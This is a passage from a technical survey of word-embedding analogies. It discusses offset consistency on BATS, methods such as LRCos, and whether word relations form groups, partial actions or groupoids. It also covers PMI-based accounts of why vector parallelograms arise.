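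Some of these figures depend heavily on how the vectors were made. Accuracy on people's nationalities fell from 19% with a two-word window to 3% with a four-word window, while accuracy on capitals stayed between 69% and 79% for every window tried. Vector size also affected relations differently. Nineteen relations were most accurate with about 1,200 entries or were still improving at that size, but fourteen peaked at a smaller size and then declined. Gladkova and colleagues suggest that once the vectors contain the information needed for a relation, further entries add noise.

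Gladkova and colleagues also note that some derivational relations, including *life* : *lifeless*, may score low because their words are rare in the corpus. They add that other derivational relations scored low even though their words were about as common as those in easier relations.

### Sorting offsets into relations

If a relation has its own offset, a program should be able to recognise the relation from the offset alone. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, using 12,458 word pairs from fifteen relations. They grouped the offsets by similarity, without using relation labels, then measured how widely each relation's pairs were scattered across the groups. A score of 0 means that all of a relation's pairs were in one group.

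With word2vec, the scatter in the offsets was 0.05 for verbs and their third-person forms, 0.07 for plurals and 0.09 for the past tense. It was 0.40 for parts and wholes and 0.44 for a category and its members, such as *animal* and *dog*. About 90% of the third-person pairs were grouped together. Most of the rest involved words like *study* and *run*, which can be nouns as well as verbs.

The region of the end words sometimes determined a pair's group more than the relation did. The past-tense group included *utensil* : *saw* because *saw* is also a past tense. Collective nouns such as *army* : *ants* fell into a large mixed group with *ambush* : *tigers* and *antibiotics* : *bacteria*. Those pairs all have a living creature as the second word, which hardly counts as a relation between the two words.

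Vylomova and colleagues then trained classifiers on labelled offsets. When every test pair belonged to one of nine relations, a linear classifier had a nearly perfect average F-score of 0.97. (The F-score combines precision, the share of accepted pairs that are right, with recall, the share of right pairs that the classifier accepts.) But this task is easier than it sounds, because a program can tell past tenses from plurals by where past-tense verbs lie in the vector space, without matching each past tense to its verb.

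When the test included random word pairs, the classifiers wrongly accepted some of them, such as *turn* : *took* as a past tense and *works* : *started* as another pair of verb forms. Precision on part-whole relations fell to 0.13, so about seven of every eight accepted pairs were wrong.

To fix this, Vylomova and colleagues added two kinds of false examples to the training data: real pairs in reverse order and shuffled pairs from the same relation. The shuffled pairs force a classifier to learn which words belong together, as well as which regions the words lie in. Fournier and colleagues later built this distinction into their score. Precision on parts and wholes rose to 0.95, while recall fell from 0.96 to 0.84. For the past tense, precision was 0.97 and recall 0.84. But for verbs with the prefix *re-*, the classifier now accepted only 13% of the right pairs. *Union* and *reunion* illustrate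 why. *Union* appears mostly in text about trade unions and *reunion* in text about social gatherings, so the offset between them reflects much more than the prefix.

These results support a common offset for grammatical forms more strongly than for *re-*. They are weaker evidence than a direct test of matching would give, because the false pairs came from random words and few would have been near misses like *turn* : *took*. A classifier can also accept a range of directions, so its success does not show that the pairs share the single offset a translation requires.

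### Averaging the pairs and learning the target class

The offset between a single pair of words is a noisy estimate of a relation. *Queen* is also the name of a band, so the offset from *king* to *queen* partly reflects that meaning as well as gender. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, tried two ways of learning a relation from many pairs. In both, they held out two of a relation's 50 pairs and learned from the other 48.

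One method, 3CosAvg, adds the average offset of the 48 pairs to the new word. The other, LRCos, is the class-based method that Rogers and colleagues later tested. It trains a logistic regression classifier to recognise the relation's end words, using the start words and some random words as counterexamples. It then multiplies each candidate's probability of belonging to that class by its cosine similarity to the new word.

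The table gives accuracy on BATS for skip-gram vectors, in percent, with the usual 3CosAdd for comparison.

| Method | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One offset (3CosAdd) | 61.0 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 9.1 |
| Average offset (3CosAvg) | 69.8 | 15.2 | 34.6 | 9.6 |
| Target class and closeness (LRCos) | 87.2 | 45.6 | 43.6 | 15.4 |

To interpret the modest gain from averaging, we can model each offset as **d** + **e**ᵢ, where **d** is common to the relation and **e**ᵢ is specific to the pair. If the **e**ᵢ are independent, averaging 48 offsets shrinks their contribution by a factor of about seven and leaves a vector close to **d**. Averaging can't remove **e**_b, the part specific to the pair being tested, so the method arrives near b + **d** when the right answer is at b + **d** + **e**_b. For derivational words, averaging added only four points,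 so the main problem was the distance between the right answers and b + **d** rather than bad examples.

LRCos tripled the derivational score on the same vectors. The embedding therefore contained the information that links *happy* to *happiness*, but not as a constant offset. Drozd and colleagues attribute the improvement to the coherence of the target class, since words ending in *-ness* have much in common. Synonyms form no such class (BATS mixes *scream* : *cry* with *loyal* : *faithful*), and LRCos improved little on them. The advantage also depended on the vectors. With GloVe, LRCos reached only 17.0% on derivational words and scored below the average offset on encyclopedic relations (40.6% against 44.8%).

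LRCos can find the right class of words but pick the wrong member. Drozd and colleagues sorted wrong answers by hand for four relations, using SVD vectors. For *create* : *recreate*, LRCos was right 48% of the time, against 26% for 3CosAdd, but another 28% of its answers had the right form and the wrong word. Similarly, for *ask* : *asks* :: *happen*, it returned *realizes*, which is in the region of third-person verbs but is not a form of *happen*.

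The offset may score higher in English because English words have few forms. On six sets of Russian noun cases, such as *yaponets* (a Japanese person) and *yapontsem* (by a Japanese person), a single offset scored 18.0% with SVD vectors, the average offset 19.2% and LRCos 43.1%. Averaging again raised the score only slightly, although the relation is purely grammatical.

### Newer embeddings

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 tested newer models on BATS without computing pairing consistency, so their evidence on matching is indirect. The most useful figures are in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, which includes Levy and Goldberg's rule that compares only the directions of the two offsets. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of 3CosAdd, then that of the direction-only rule, with the input words excluded as answers.

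| Vectors | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 77.5, 35.5 | 31.9, 5.4 | 13.7, 7.0 | 6.2, 0.3 |
| GloVe | 72.0, 39.5 | 35.1, 8.9 | 26.2, 12.2 | 6.0, 0.3 |
| ada-002 (OpenAI) | 76.1, 54.6 | 67.7, 32.3 | 11.5, 5.2 | 9.7, 0.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B (Meta) | 23.0, 6.6 | 27.1, 13.0 | 5.5, 1.3 | 2.3, 0.1 |

Ada-002, a model built to produce embeddings, has clearly more regular directions for word forms than the older vectors. One likely reason is that it reads words in pieces, so *happy* and *happiness* can share some of their input, while word2vec treats them as unrelated symbols. On facts about the world it does no better than word2vec. The low scores of LLaMA2 don't prove that it lacks these relations. The vectors come from the last layer of a model trained to predict the next piece of text, and that layer has little reason to store a tidy description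 of a word given in isolation. (Word2vec's derivational score is also twice what Fournier and colleagues found, probably because the list of candidate answers was much shorter, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.)

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) gave GPT-J, an open language model, prompts expressing each BATS relation. They took a word's vector from a middle layer and tried to predict the final-layer vector that determines the model's answer. Multiplying the middle-layer vector by a single matrix per relation reproduced the model's answer 90% of the time for fourteen relations between word forms, but only 40% of the time for the others. Adding the average difference between the two vectors failed on word forms but did well on facts and meanings, which appears to reverse the usual order.

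This doesn't contradict the word2vec results, because the two vectors come from different layers, and the added vector has to make up for all the processing in between. The number of possible answers probably matters too. The plurals began with 47 different tokens (the pieces of text the model processes), but the nationalities began with only 13. A vector that always shifts the output towards a few common nationalities can be right fairly often, but this works less well for plurals because each one needs its own noun.

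Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked for a looser kind of regularity in GloVe and two newer models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. They extended BATS to 100 start words or more per relation and sought two matrices L and R for which

L**a** + R**b** = 0

exactly when a and b are a related pair. The error was zero for all inflectional and derivational relations in all three models. For encyclopedic relations it averaged between 0.45 and 0.47, and for lexicographic ones between 0.81 and 0.92.

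The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Each GloVe pair has 600 numbers, 300 per word, and the derivational relations have between 101 and 202 pairs. With so few pairs, there are almost always matrices that send every listed pair to zero and no other combination of the listed words. Shuffled pairs would generally pass too, so the test can't distinguish matching from memorising the listed pairs.

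The high errors arise when a relation's pairs share words, because the equation can then also hold for pairs outside the relation. Suppose *Canada* : *English*, *Canada* : *French* and *Australia* : *English* satisfy the equation. Adding the equations for the last two pairs and subtracting the first gives L(*Australia*) + R(*French*) = 0, so *Australia* : *French* must satisfy it too, whatever the embedding. This fits the GloVe results of Nedumpozhimana and colleagues, where the error was 1.30 for parts and wholes, whose pairs share many words, and 0.33 for opposites like *up* and *down*, whose pairs share few.

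## Inverses, repetition and composition of word relations

A group action requires each relation to give every word exactly one answer, including the words that are themselves answers, and never to give two words the same answer. No reversible map can pair countries with their languages, whatever the embedding, because *Canada* has two languages and shares one of them with *Australia*. A dictionary and an atlas are enough to check other relations in the same way, without using any vectors.

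### What a dictionary rules out

The past-tense relation maps *walk* to *walked* but can't be applied again, because *walked* has no past tense. It maps *split* and *put* to themselves. *Lie* becomes *lay*, and *lay*, which is also a base form, becomes *laid*. The two uses of *lay* belong to different verbs, but word2vec has only one vector per spelling. *Bath* and *bathe* both become *bathed*, while *dream* becomes *dreamed* or *dreamt*.

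Plurals behave much the same way. *Deer* is its own plural, and *axe* and *axis* share the plural *axes*. Countries and capitals pair almost one to one, but South Africa has three capitals (Pretoria, Cape Town and Bloemfontein), and Bolivia has its constitutional capital in Sucre and its government in La Paz. *Singapore* is its own capital. Adjective sequences such as *big*, *bigger*, *biggest* end after three forms. *Good* and *well* share the comparative *better*.

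Antonymy is symmetric as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) defines the term, because it contains the reverse of each of its pairs, such as *cold* : *hot* for *hot* : *cold*. But it is not an involution, which would require each word to have exactly one opposite. *Old* is the opposite of both *young* and *new*, so taking the opposite of *young* twice can lead to *new*. The same paper describes a reciprocity test, in which a language model should name each word of a symmetric pair when given the other. A model that gives only one opposite per word can't pass this test on both *old* : *young* and *old* : *new*.

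Hypernymy, the relation from a word to a more general one, fails more badly because both *dog* and *cat* lead to *animal*. The reversed relation sends *animal* to *dog*, *cat* and hundreds of other words, so it isn't a map. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that an inverse relation reverse the list of pairs, which is possible for any relation. A single offset **v** can't take both *dog* and *cat* exactly to *animal* unless the two words have the same vector.

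Hypernymy is also asymmetric and transitive, as *Hypernym Detection Using Strict Partial Order Networks* (2019) notes. *Mammal* is a hypernym of *dog*, and *animal* is a hypernym of both, so if a single offset represented hypernymy, adding it once would have to give the same result as adding it twice. *Evaluating the Complementarity of Taxonomic Relation Extraction Methods Across Different Languages* (2018) describes an attempt by Pocostales to find hypernyms by adding the average offset of 200 pairs. Pocostales concluded that a simple average could not easily capture such varied relations.

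| Relation | Applies to | One-to-one? | Repeatable? | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | base forms of verbs | nearly | rarely (*split*; *lie*, *lay*, *laid*) | past form to base form |
| Plural | singular nouns | nearly | rarely (*deer*) | plural to singular |
| Capital | countries | nearly | rarely (*Singapore*) | capital to country |
| One step of comparison | adjectives and their comparatives | nearly | once | one step down |
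| Male to female | male words | nearly | no | female to male |
| Opposite | words with an opposite | no | yes, but it may not lead back | the same list of pairs |
| Hypernym | most nouns | no | until the most general word | a list of pairs, not a map |
| Next month | twelve months | yes | without end | previous month |

Only the months meet every requirement, and only among themselves. The instruction becomes a group action on the whole vocabulary if it leaves all other words in place. The first five relations partly meet the requirements. They are reversible apart from a few clashes, but they cover a small part of the vocabulary, and their answers mostly fall outside that part.

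### Partial bijections and inverse semigroups

A partial bijection is a one-to-one pairing between two subsets of a set, and is undefined elsewhere. If we exclude clashes such as *bath* and *bathe*, which share the past form *bathed*, the past tense is a partial bijection P from base forms to past forms. Its inverse, P⁻¹, maps each past form back to its base form.

The composite of two partial bijections applies the first and then the second, wherever both steps are defined. Let C be one step of comparison, which takes *big* to *bigger* and *bigger* to *biggest*. Then C² takes *big* to *biggest* but is undefined for *bigger*, and C³ is undefined for every word. This empty map is still a partial bijection. In *Graded Semigroups* (2020) it is the zero element, since composing any map with it gives the empty map.

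A relation and its inverse cancel only on the words they apply to. P⁻¹P takes a verb to its past tense and back, so it maps *walk* to itself but is undefined for *banana*. It is the identity on base forms and PP⁻¹ is the identity on past forms, whereas in a group both products would equal the same identity element.

Lawson (2020), in *Primer on inverse semigroups I*, gives the general definition. A semigroup is a set with an associative operation. It is an inverse semigroup if every member s has exactly one partner s⁻¹ for which

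s = s s⁻¹ s and s⁻¹ = s⁻¹ s s⁻¹.

P satisfies the first equation because going from *walk* to *walked*, back to *walk* and forward again has the same result as going forward once. All the partial bijections on a vocabulary form an inverse semigroup. By the Wagner–Preston theorem, every inverse semigroup is a copy of some collection of partial bijections, much as every group is a copy of some collection of rearrangements.

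Lawson also shows that an inverse semigroup is a group if and only if it has exactly one idempotent, meaning a member e with ee = e. Among partial bijections, the idempotents are the identities on subsets. The past-tense relation P gives two of these, P⁻¹P and PP⁻¹, so an inverse semigroup containing P is not a group.

Partial bijections have an ordering that groups lack, because one map can be a restriction of another. For example, the past-tense map can be restricted to regular verbs. Two maps can sometimes be merged into a larger one. BATS lists regular and irregular plurals separately, and merging the two lists gives a partial bijection unless they clash, as they would if one list contained *axe* : *axes* and the other *axis* : *axes*.

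We can still get a group by treating some of these maps as equal. Lawson proves that the most economical way to do this is to equate two maps whenever the collection contains a common restriction of both. With word relations, however, the resulting group has only one member. The past tense followed by "go to the capital" applies to no word, so the collection contains the empty map. The empty map is a restriction of every map, so all the maps become equal. Even without other relations, the past tense map P becomes equal to the identity, which leaves every word unchanged. If we leave aside chains such as *lie*, *lay*, *laid*, P² applies only to *split* and similar verbs, and it leaves them unchanged, so it is a restriction of both P and the identity.

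### Partial actions

A gentler approach keeps the group but lets each of its members act on only part of the vocabulary. Exel (2015), in *Partial Dynamical Systems, Fell Bundles and Applications*, defines a partial action of a group G on a set X by giving each member g of G a map θ_g between two subsets of X, subject to two rules:

- the identity of the group leaves every element of X in place;
- if θ_h has an answer for x, and θ_g has an answer for the result, then θ_gh must take x to the same place.

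The second rule lets θ_gh have answers that the two-step route lacks. In an ordinary group action, the two must agree everywhere.

Any partial bijection gives a partial action of the integers. For the past tense, 1 acts as P, −1 as P⁻¹ and 2 as P². The rule for combining 1 and −1 holds because applying P⁻¹ and then P returns the original word wherever P⁻¹ is defined.

Exel obtains many partial actions by starting with an ordinary action on a larger set and keeping only the moves that begin and end in a chosen subset. A vector offset fits this construction, since repeated translation by **v** acts on the whole space and restricts to a partial action on the word vectors. By the finite-set proof, this restriction cannot be a full action unless **v** is zero. If every tense parallelogram were exact, translation by the tense offset would map *walk* to *walked*, and likewise for every other verb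 whose past form differs from its present form. It still couldn't map *split* to itself, because a nonzero translation moves every point.

Exel proves that every partial action can be extended to a full one if we allow new elements, and that the smallest extension is essentially unique. For the past tense, the extension adds elements that are not words: one for the past tense of *walked*, another for the past tense of that, and so on forever in both directions. It also adds such elements to form an endless chain through *the*.

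We could instead extend the past-tense map to every word without adding new words to the vocabulary. In a finite vocabulary, the number of words with no past tense equals the number that are not the past tense of any word, so we could match the first set to the second in any way we liked. *Walked* might map to *walk* or to *banana*. An extension to a full group action therefore always exists, so finding one is not evidence about language.

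### A gender-by-number table with a missing word

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | *king* | *queen* |
| Plural | *kings* | *queens* |

Let G swap male and female in this table, and let N swap singular and plural. Applying both to *king* gives *queens* in either order, through *queen* if G comes first and through *kings* if N does. The order makes no difference for the other three words either, so G and N commute. Together with "swap both" and "do nothing", they form a group of four elements that acts on the four words.

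Now suppose that *queen* is missing from the vocabulary. *King* can still reach *queens* by changing number first and then gender, but not in the other order, which passes through *queen*. Going from *queens* back to *king* works only if gender changes first. The two orders are now different partial bijections, so G and N don't commute. They still fit a partial action, because both orders are restrictions of "swap both", which exchanges *king* and *queens* directly. A partial action requires only that two successive changes, when both are possible, lead to the same word as the combined change.

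Exel's extension theorem restores the missing cell. The construction combines each of the four group members with each of the three remaining words, which gives twelve expressions such as "swap the gender of *king*". It treats two expressions as equal if they lead to the same place under the partial action. This leaves four places, three of which contain a word. The fourth is empty, and "swap the gender of *king*", "swap the number of *queens*" and "swap both for *kings*" all lead to it. The analogy formula does something similar with vectors when it computes *queens* − *kings* + *king*, then searches for a word near the result.

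Adding two offsets to a word's vector gives the same point in either order, even when the corresponding word relations can be applied in only one order. For example, the capital of *France* is *Paris*, whose adjective is *Parisian*, but the adjective for *France* is *French*, which has no capital.

### Groupoids and the tiled floor

A finite set can have an obvious pattern but very few symmetries. Weinstein (1996), in *Groupoids*, illustrates this with a tiled bathroom floor. Infinitely many translations carry an endless plane of identical rectangular tiles onto itself. If the tiles cover only a rectangular room, any translation moves some of them outside the room, and only four symmetries remain, even though the pattern still visibly repeats.

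He solves this by recording each move with its start and end points, and keeping it if both points are in the room. The result is a groupoid, which we can picture as a set of arrows between points. Two arrows combine only if the second starts where the first ends. Combination is associative, every point has an identity arrow, and every arrow has an inverse pointing the other way.

A vocabulary can be treated as a groupoid, like the tiled room. The past tense gives one arrow from *walk* to *walked*, another from *jump* to *jumped*, and so on for other verbs. Exel builds a groupoid from any partial action this way and labels each arrow with the group element that produced it. *Walk* and *walked* then form one orbit, and the only arrow from *walk* to itself is the identity. *Split* is its own past tense, so it has infinitely many arrows to itself, one for each number of times we can apply or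 undo the past tense.

We learn little about language by calling word relations a groupoid, because any set becomes one if we draw exactly one arrow from each element to every element, including itself. The four royal words then form a groupoid with sixteen arrows, but the unrelated words *banana* and *Tuesday* also form one, with four. The labels are essential because they mark *man* → *woman* and *king* → *queen* as the same relation, and we can then ask whether the embedding gives both arrows the same offset.

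### The argument for a full group

*NagE* (Yang, Sha and Hong, 2020) argues that modelling the relations in a knowledge graph requires a full group. A model should be able to represent the inverse of any relation and the composition of any two. Composing a relation with its inverse gives an identity, and composition is automatically associative. These properties define a group, so the paper concludes that group theory emerges from the problem itself.

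The argument is that an inverse or a combination "may exist" in the graph, so the model should have room for it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that not every inverse or combination is a meaningful relation. Their argument therefore supports having a group in the model, but doesn't show that the relations form one. A partial action also has room for inverses and combinations, but doesn't require each one to apply everywhere.

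A full group also requires every relation to cancel with its inverse, which is wrong for many relations. Guu, Miller and Liang (2015), in *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, consider the relation from people to the institutions where they work. Following it from one person and then back should lead to everyone at the same institution. With offsets, adding **r** and then subtracting it leads back only to the first person. *HousE* (2022) similarly says that translations can handle inverses and compositions, but not relations in which one item has several partners. *Group Representation Theory for Knowledge Graph Embedding* favors the group view but acknowledges that it may be too rigid for such relations.

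### Running offsets backwards

If the offset from *Athens* to *Greece* also takes *Paris* to *France*, subtracting it from *France* should give *Paris*. The drop in accuracy on Linzen's reversed questions shows that this often fails after rounding. The two rounded maps are therefore not inverses, even for capitals, where the relation is nearly a partial bijection. The offsets may still agree, since other words close to the answers could cause the same failures.

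### Adding one offset after another

The analogy test already includes the simplest test of composition. Adding the step from *king* to *queen* and the step from *king* to *kings* to the vector for *king* gives *queen* + *kings* − *king*, the point that the test computes for "*king* is to *kings* as *queen* is to what?" A stricter test would take both steps from unrelated pairs, such as *man* : *woman* and *cat* : *cats*. Such tests seem to be rare for vectors trained on plain text.

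Errors would probably accumulate if the result were rounded to a word after each step. Based on Abe and colleagues' word2vec scores on the Google set, a gender step followed by a plural step would succeed about 76% of the time with the input words excluded as answers and 1.5% with them allowed, if the errors in the two steps were independent.

Guu and colleagues tested chains of offsets on knowledge graphs. They trained TransE, which represents each relation as an offset, on single facts, then tested it on questions that required several relations in a row. On WordNet, it ranked a correct answer in the top ten 13.8% of the time. They attribute the low score to cascading errors, since each step lands slightly off the right entity and the next step starts from there. Training on chains as well as single facts raised the figure to 43.5%. On Freebase, a graph of facts about people and places,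 it rose only from 45.4% to 50.5%.

On WordNet, offsets that fit single steps don't necessarily fit several steps in a row. The vectors were trained on the graph itself, and word2vec has no comparable training on chains of relations.

A different kind of composition works in some cases inside a language model. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a single vector can make a model perform a task. Given several examples of a task in its prompt, GPT-J produces internal activity from which the researchers extracted a "function vector". Adding this vector at a middle layer made GPT-J perform the task without examples. They then tried to build the instruction "give the capital of the last country in the list" from three simpler ones:

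last capital = last item + first capital − first item.

The table gives the percent accuracy of the composed vector, a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and a prompt containing ten examples.

| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Capitalise the word | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
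| Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| Opposite | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| Translate into French | 45 | 16 | 6 |

The composed vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks and beat the examples on three. The two parts of each instruction commute, since the capital of the last country is also the last item in the list of capitals. But the parallelogram consists of instructions rather than words. The function vectors lost much of their effect when added in late layers, so they seem to trigger further nonlinear processing rather than turn *France* into *Paris* by addition.

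### A learned group operation

Perhaps word relations do obey a group operation, just not ordinary addition. Abe and colleagues tried to learn a better one. Their Abelian group network ("Abelian" means commutative) combines two vectors by

x ∘ y = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + φ(y)),

where φ is a reversible neural network. It moves both vectors to new positions, adds them there and moves the sum back. The identity is φ⁻¹(0), and the inverse of x is φ⁻¹(−φ(x)). The answer to an analogy becomes

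φ⁻¹(φ(a*) − φ(a) + φ(b)).

The choice of φ can change the answer to an analogy between ordinary numbers. If φ leaves numbers unchanged, the answer to "1 is to 2 as 3 is to what?" is 2 − 1 + 3 = 4. If φ is the logarithm, the operation becomes multiplication and the answer is 2 / 1 × 3 = 6.

Abe and colleagues kept the word2vec vectors fixed and trained φ on 60% of the word pairs in each BATS relation. They used another 20% to choose settings and the remaining 20% for the final test of 3,314 questions. For comparison, they trained an ordinary neural network to correct the vector a* − a + b. When the input words were allowed as answers, overall accuracy rose from 5.34% for plain word2vec to 20.82% for the group network. When they were excluded, it rose from 26.07% to 32.14%. The table gives the scores by type, in percent. The paper's summary swaps the labels of the last two types, as its counts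 for individual relations show.

| Relation type | word2vec, allowed | Ordinary network, allowed | Group network, allowed | word2vec, barred | Ordinary network, barred | Group network, barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 11.1 | 35.2 | 48.3 | 68.2 | 36.0 | 72.9 |
| Derivational | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 11.7 | 1.9 | 11.1 |
| Encyclopedic | 8.2 | 24.4 | 27.2 | 13.1 | 23.9 | 32.4 |
| Lexicographic | 2.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

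The group network clearly learned something useful, and it avoided the ordinary network's collapse on grammatical forms when the input words were barred. This isn't evidence of a group in language, because the formula satisfies the group rules for any reversible φ, even one with random settings, so no result could have shown that the rules fail. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) distinguishes models trained on a group operation from models trained on natural text whose statistics happen to have a group symmetry, whereas here the group comes from the network's design.

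The learned operation also has the same limits as an offset, because in the new positions φ(x) it is ordinary addition. The finite-set proof therefore applies, and no member of this group except the identity can map the vocabulary onto itself. No other member can be an involution either, because adding a nonzero vector twice never gives zero. A member that leaves *split* exactly in place must be the identity, which would leave *do* in place too. The network can give *split* as its own past tense only when the result lands close to *split* and is rounded to it.

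Most of the improvement comes from relations that no group action on words could represent. With the input words barred, the network answered 201 more questions correctly than word2vec, and five relations account for 174 of these:

| Relation | Questions | word2vec correct | Group network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and shelter | 90 | 2 | 53 |
| Animal and hypernym | 90 | 7 | 51 |
| Animal and young | 90 | 5 | 47 |
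| Thing and colour | 90 | 12 | 33 |
| Animal and sound | 90 | 3 | 19 |
| Country and capital | 56 | 18 | 5 |
| Male and female | 90 | 43 | 38 |

In the first five relations, several words often share an answer. The network can send different animals to different points that all lie nearest to the same word, so being reversible on points doesn't make it reversible on words. Results for capitals and gender, which are much closer to partial bijections, got worse. The group network does best on the verb forms, with 434 correct answers out of 540 compared with 365 for word2vec.

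It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the group operation, because the two trained networks differ in reversibility as well as in how they combine the words. Applying a reversible network to the ordinary a* − a + b would separate the two effects, but Abe and colleagues report no such comparison.

On the Google set, the trained group network raised accuracy from 20.64% to 29.04% when the input words were allowed as answers, but lowered it from 73.59% to 60.67% when they were excluded. Accuracy on gender analogies rose in both cases, from 32.6% to 67.4% with the input words allowed and from 84.6% to 88.5% with them excluded. On capitals of the world with the input words excluded, plain addition scored 79.1% and the learned operation 59.4%.

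## Which word statistics produce parallelograms

Neither word2vec nor GloVe trains on analogies, so any parallelogram among their vectors has to come from the text. What must be true of a text for *woman* − *man* to equal *queen* − *king*? The usual answer goes back to the ratios behind GloVe. Let p(x|king) be the probability that a word near *king* is x. The condition is

p(x|king) / p(x|queen) = p(x|man) / p(x|woman)

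for every word x in the vocabulary. If *she* is ten times as common near *queen* as near *king*, it must be ten times as common near *woman* as near *man*. *Crown* can be much more common near the two royal words than near the other two. But if it is equally common near *king* and *queen*, it must be equally common near *man* and *woman*.

### From equal ratios to equal offsets

The co-occurrence ratio M(x, king) equals p(x|king) / p(x). The factor p(x) cancels when we divide M(x, king) by M(x, queen), so taking logarithms of the condition gives

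PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen) = PMI(x, man) − PMI(x, woman).

If each word's vector is simply its list of PMI values, this is already a parallelogram. For word2vec vectors that reproduce every PMI value exactly, apart from the constant log k, the constant cancels too. Writing **c**ₓ for the vector of x as a neighbour, we get

**c**ₓ · (*king* − *queen* − *man* + *woman*) = 0.

The vector in parentheses is at right angles to the neighbour vector of every word. If the neighbour vectors span the whole space, the vector in parentheses must be zero, so the four words form a parallelogram. Every step also works in reverse, so the ratio condition and the parallelogram are equivalent for exact vectors. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves this equivalence.

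Real text won't satisfy the condition for every x. For example, *bee* presumably occurs far more often near *queen* than near *king*, with no similar difference between *woman* and *man*. Trained vectors also don't reproduce PMI exactly. Korchinski and colleagues ask how good the approximation is and how many entries a vector needs for the argument to work.

### The shifted-PMI theorem

Ethayarajh and colleagues also derive a condition that is easier to measure. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

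csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y),

which is the same as log [p(x|y) p(y|x)]. It is high when each word often turns up near the other. Their theorem gives three conditions for one offset to fit a set of word pairs exactly:

- csPMI is the same for every pair;
- for any two pairs, csPMI between the two first words equals csPMI between the two second words;
- the PMI lists of the four words lie in one plane.

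The theorem assumes that the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, that each word's neighbour vector is its word vector multiplied by a common factor λ, and that every word has the same probability ρ of occurring near itself. Substituting PMI values for the dot products in the squared distance between two words then gives

λ‖**x** − **y**‖² = 2 log ρ − csPMI(x, y).

So two word pairs with equal csPMI have offsets of equal length, and the first two conditions together make opposite sides of the figure formed by the four words equal in length.

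Ethayarajh and colleagues present the three conditions as both necessary and sufficient for a parallelogram, but the conditions can hold without one. Suppose *man* is at (0, 0), *woman* at (1, 1), *king* at (3, 1) and *queen* at (4, 0). All four points lie in a plane and opposite sides have equal length, yet the offset from *man* to *woman* is (1, 1) and the offset from *king* to *queen* is (1, −1). The conditions are sufficient only if something else rules out this crossed arrangement. The ratio condition does rule it out, because it compares the offsets themselves and not just their lengths.

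Ethayarajh and colleagues measured csPMI on Wikipedia for the relations in the Google set and compared its variance with the accuracy of the vector arithmetic. Some of their results are below.

| Relation | Median co-occurrences per pair | Variance of csPMI | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 3,436.5 | 0.345 | 95.4 |
| Plural nouns | 342.5 | 0.590 | 87.7 |
| Past tense | 444 | 1.022 | 65.1 |
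| Gender (family) | 1,855 | 2.897 | 83.6 |
| Opposites | 49 | 3.003 | 55.4 |
| Currency | 19 | 4.008 | 9.2 |

Across all fourteen relations, the correlation between variance and accuracy was −0.70. Currency fits the theorem best. Its variance of 4.008 means the product p(x|y) p(y|x) typically differs from its average by a factor of about 7.4, compared with 1.8 for capitals. The offsets from countries to currencies should therefore have quite different lengths, and the arithmetic almost always fails. Gender fits less well, since its accuracy is higher than the past tense's although its variance is nearly three times as large.

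Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the currency failures to rarity. A country and its currency typically occur together only 19 times in Wikipedia, so small changes in the count matter, and word2vec also fits rare pairs less closely. The first effect looks too small to explain the variance in csPMI. If occurrences were independent, a count of 19 would fluctuate by about 23%, which would add only about 0.2 to that variance. Some of the remaining variance probably comes from real differences between currencies. Several countries use a dinar, for example, so *Algeria* is presumably less likely to appear near *dinar* than *Japan* is near *yen*.

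The theorem also predicts that analogies may fail for words with several meanings, because csPMI is calculated from all their uses together. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect *open* : *closed* :: *high* : *low* to fail for this reason, although it makes sense to a reader.

### The paraphrase account

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, reject the idea that word and neighbour vectors are copies of each other, because the PMI values would then be dot products within a single set of vectors, and no such set exists for typical text. Their own explanation starts from paraphrase. *King* paraphrases the set {*man*, *royal*} if the words near *king* have the same distribution as the words near *man* and *royal* when those two occur together.

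Two sets of words can paraphrase each other in the same way. For the royal analogy, the sets are {*king*, *woman*} and {*man*, *queen*}. To see how a parallelogram follows, take any context word c and add two PMI values:

PMI(c, king) + PMI(c, woman) = log [p(king|c) p(woman|c) / (p(king) p(woman))].

If *king* and *woman* occur independently of each other, both near c and in the text as a whole, each product on the right is the probability of seeing both words, and the right side equals log [p(c|king, woman) / p(c)]. The same holds for *man* and *queen*. If {*king*, *woman*} and {*man*, *queen*} paraphrase each other, c is equally likely near either set, so the two sums are equal and the PMI lists form a parallelogram.

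*King* and *woman* are far from independent in real text, so Allen and Hospedales write the gap between *queen* and *king* − *man* + *woman* as a paraphrase error plus several dependence errors. The gap can be small even when the dependence errors are large, because those for {*king*, *woman*} can cancel those for {*man*, *queen*}. They computed the errors for this analogy on text8, a corpus of 100 million characters from Wikipedia, and the total was smallest for *queen*. But the total error is the difference between a word's vector and *king* − *man* + *woman*, so this result only restates that *queen* is the nearest word.

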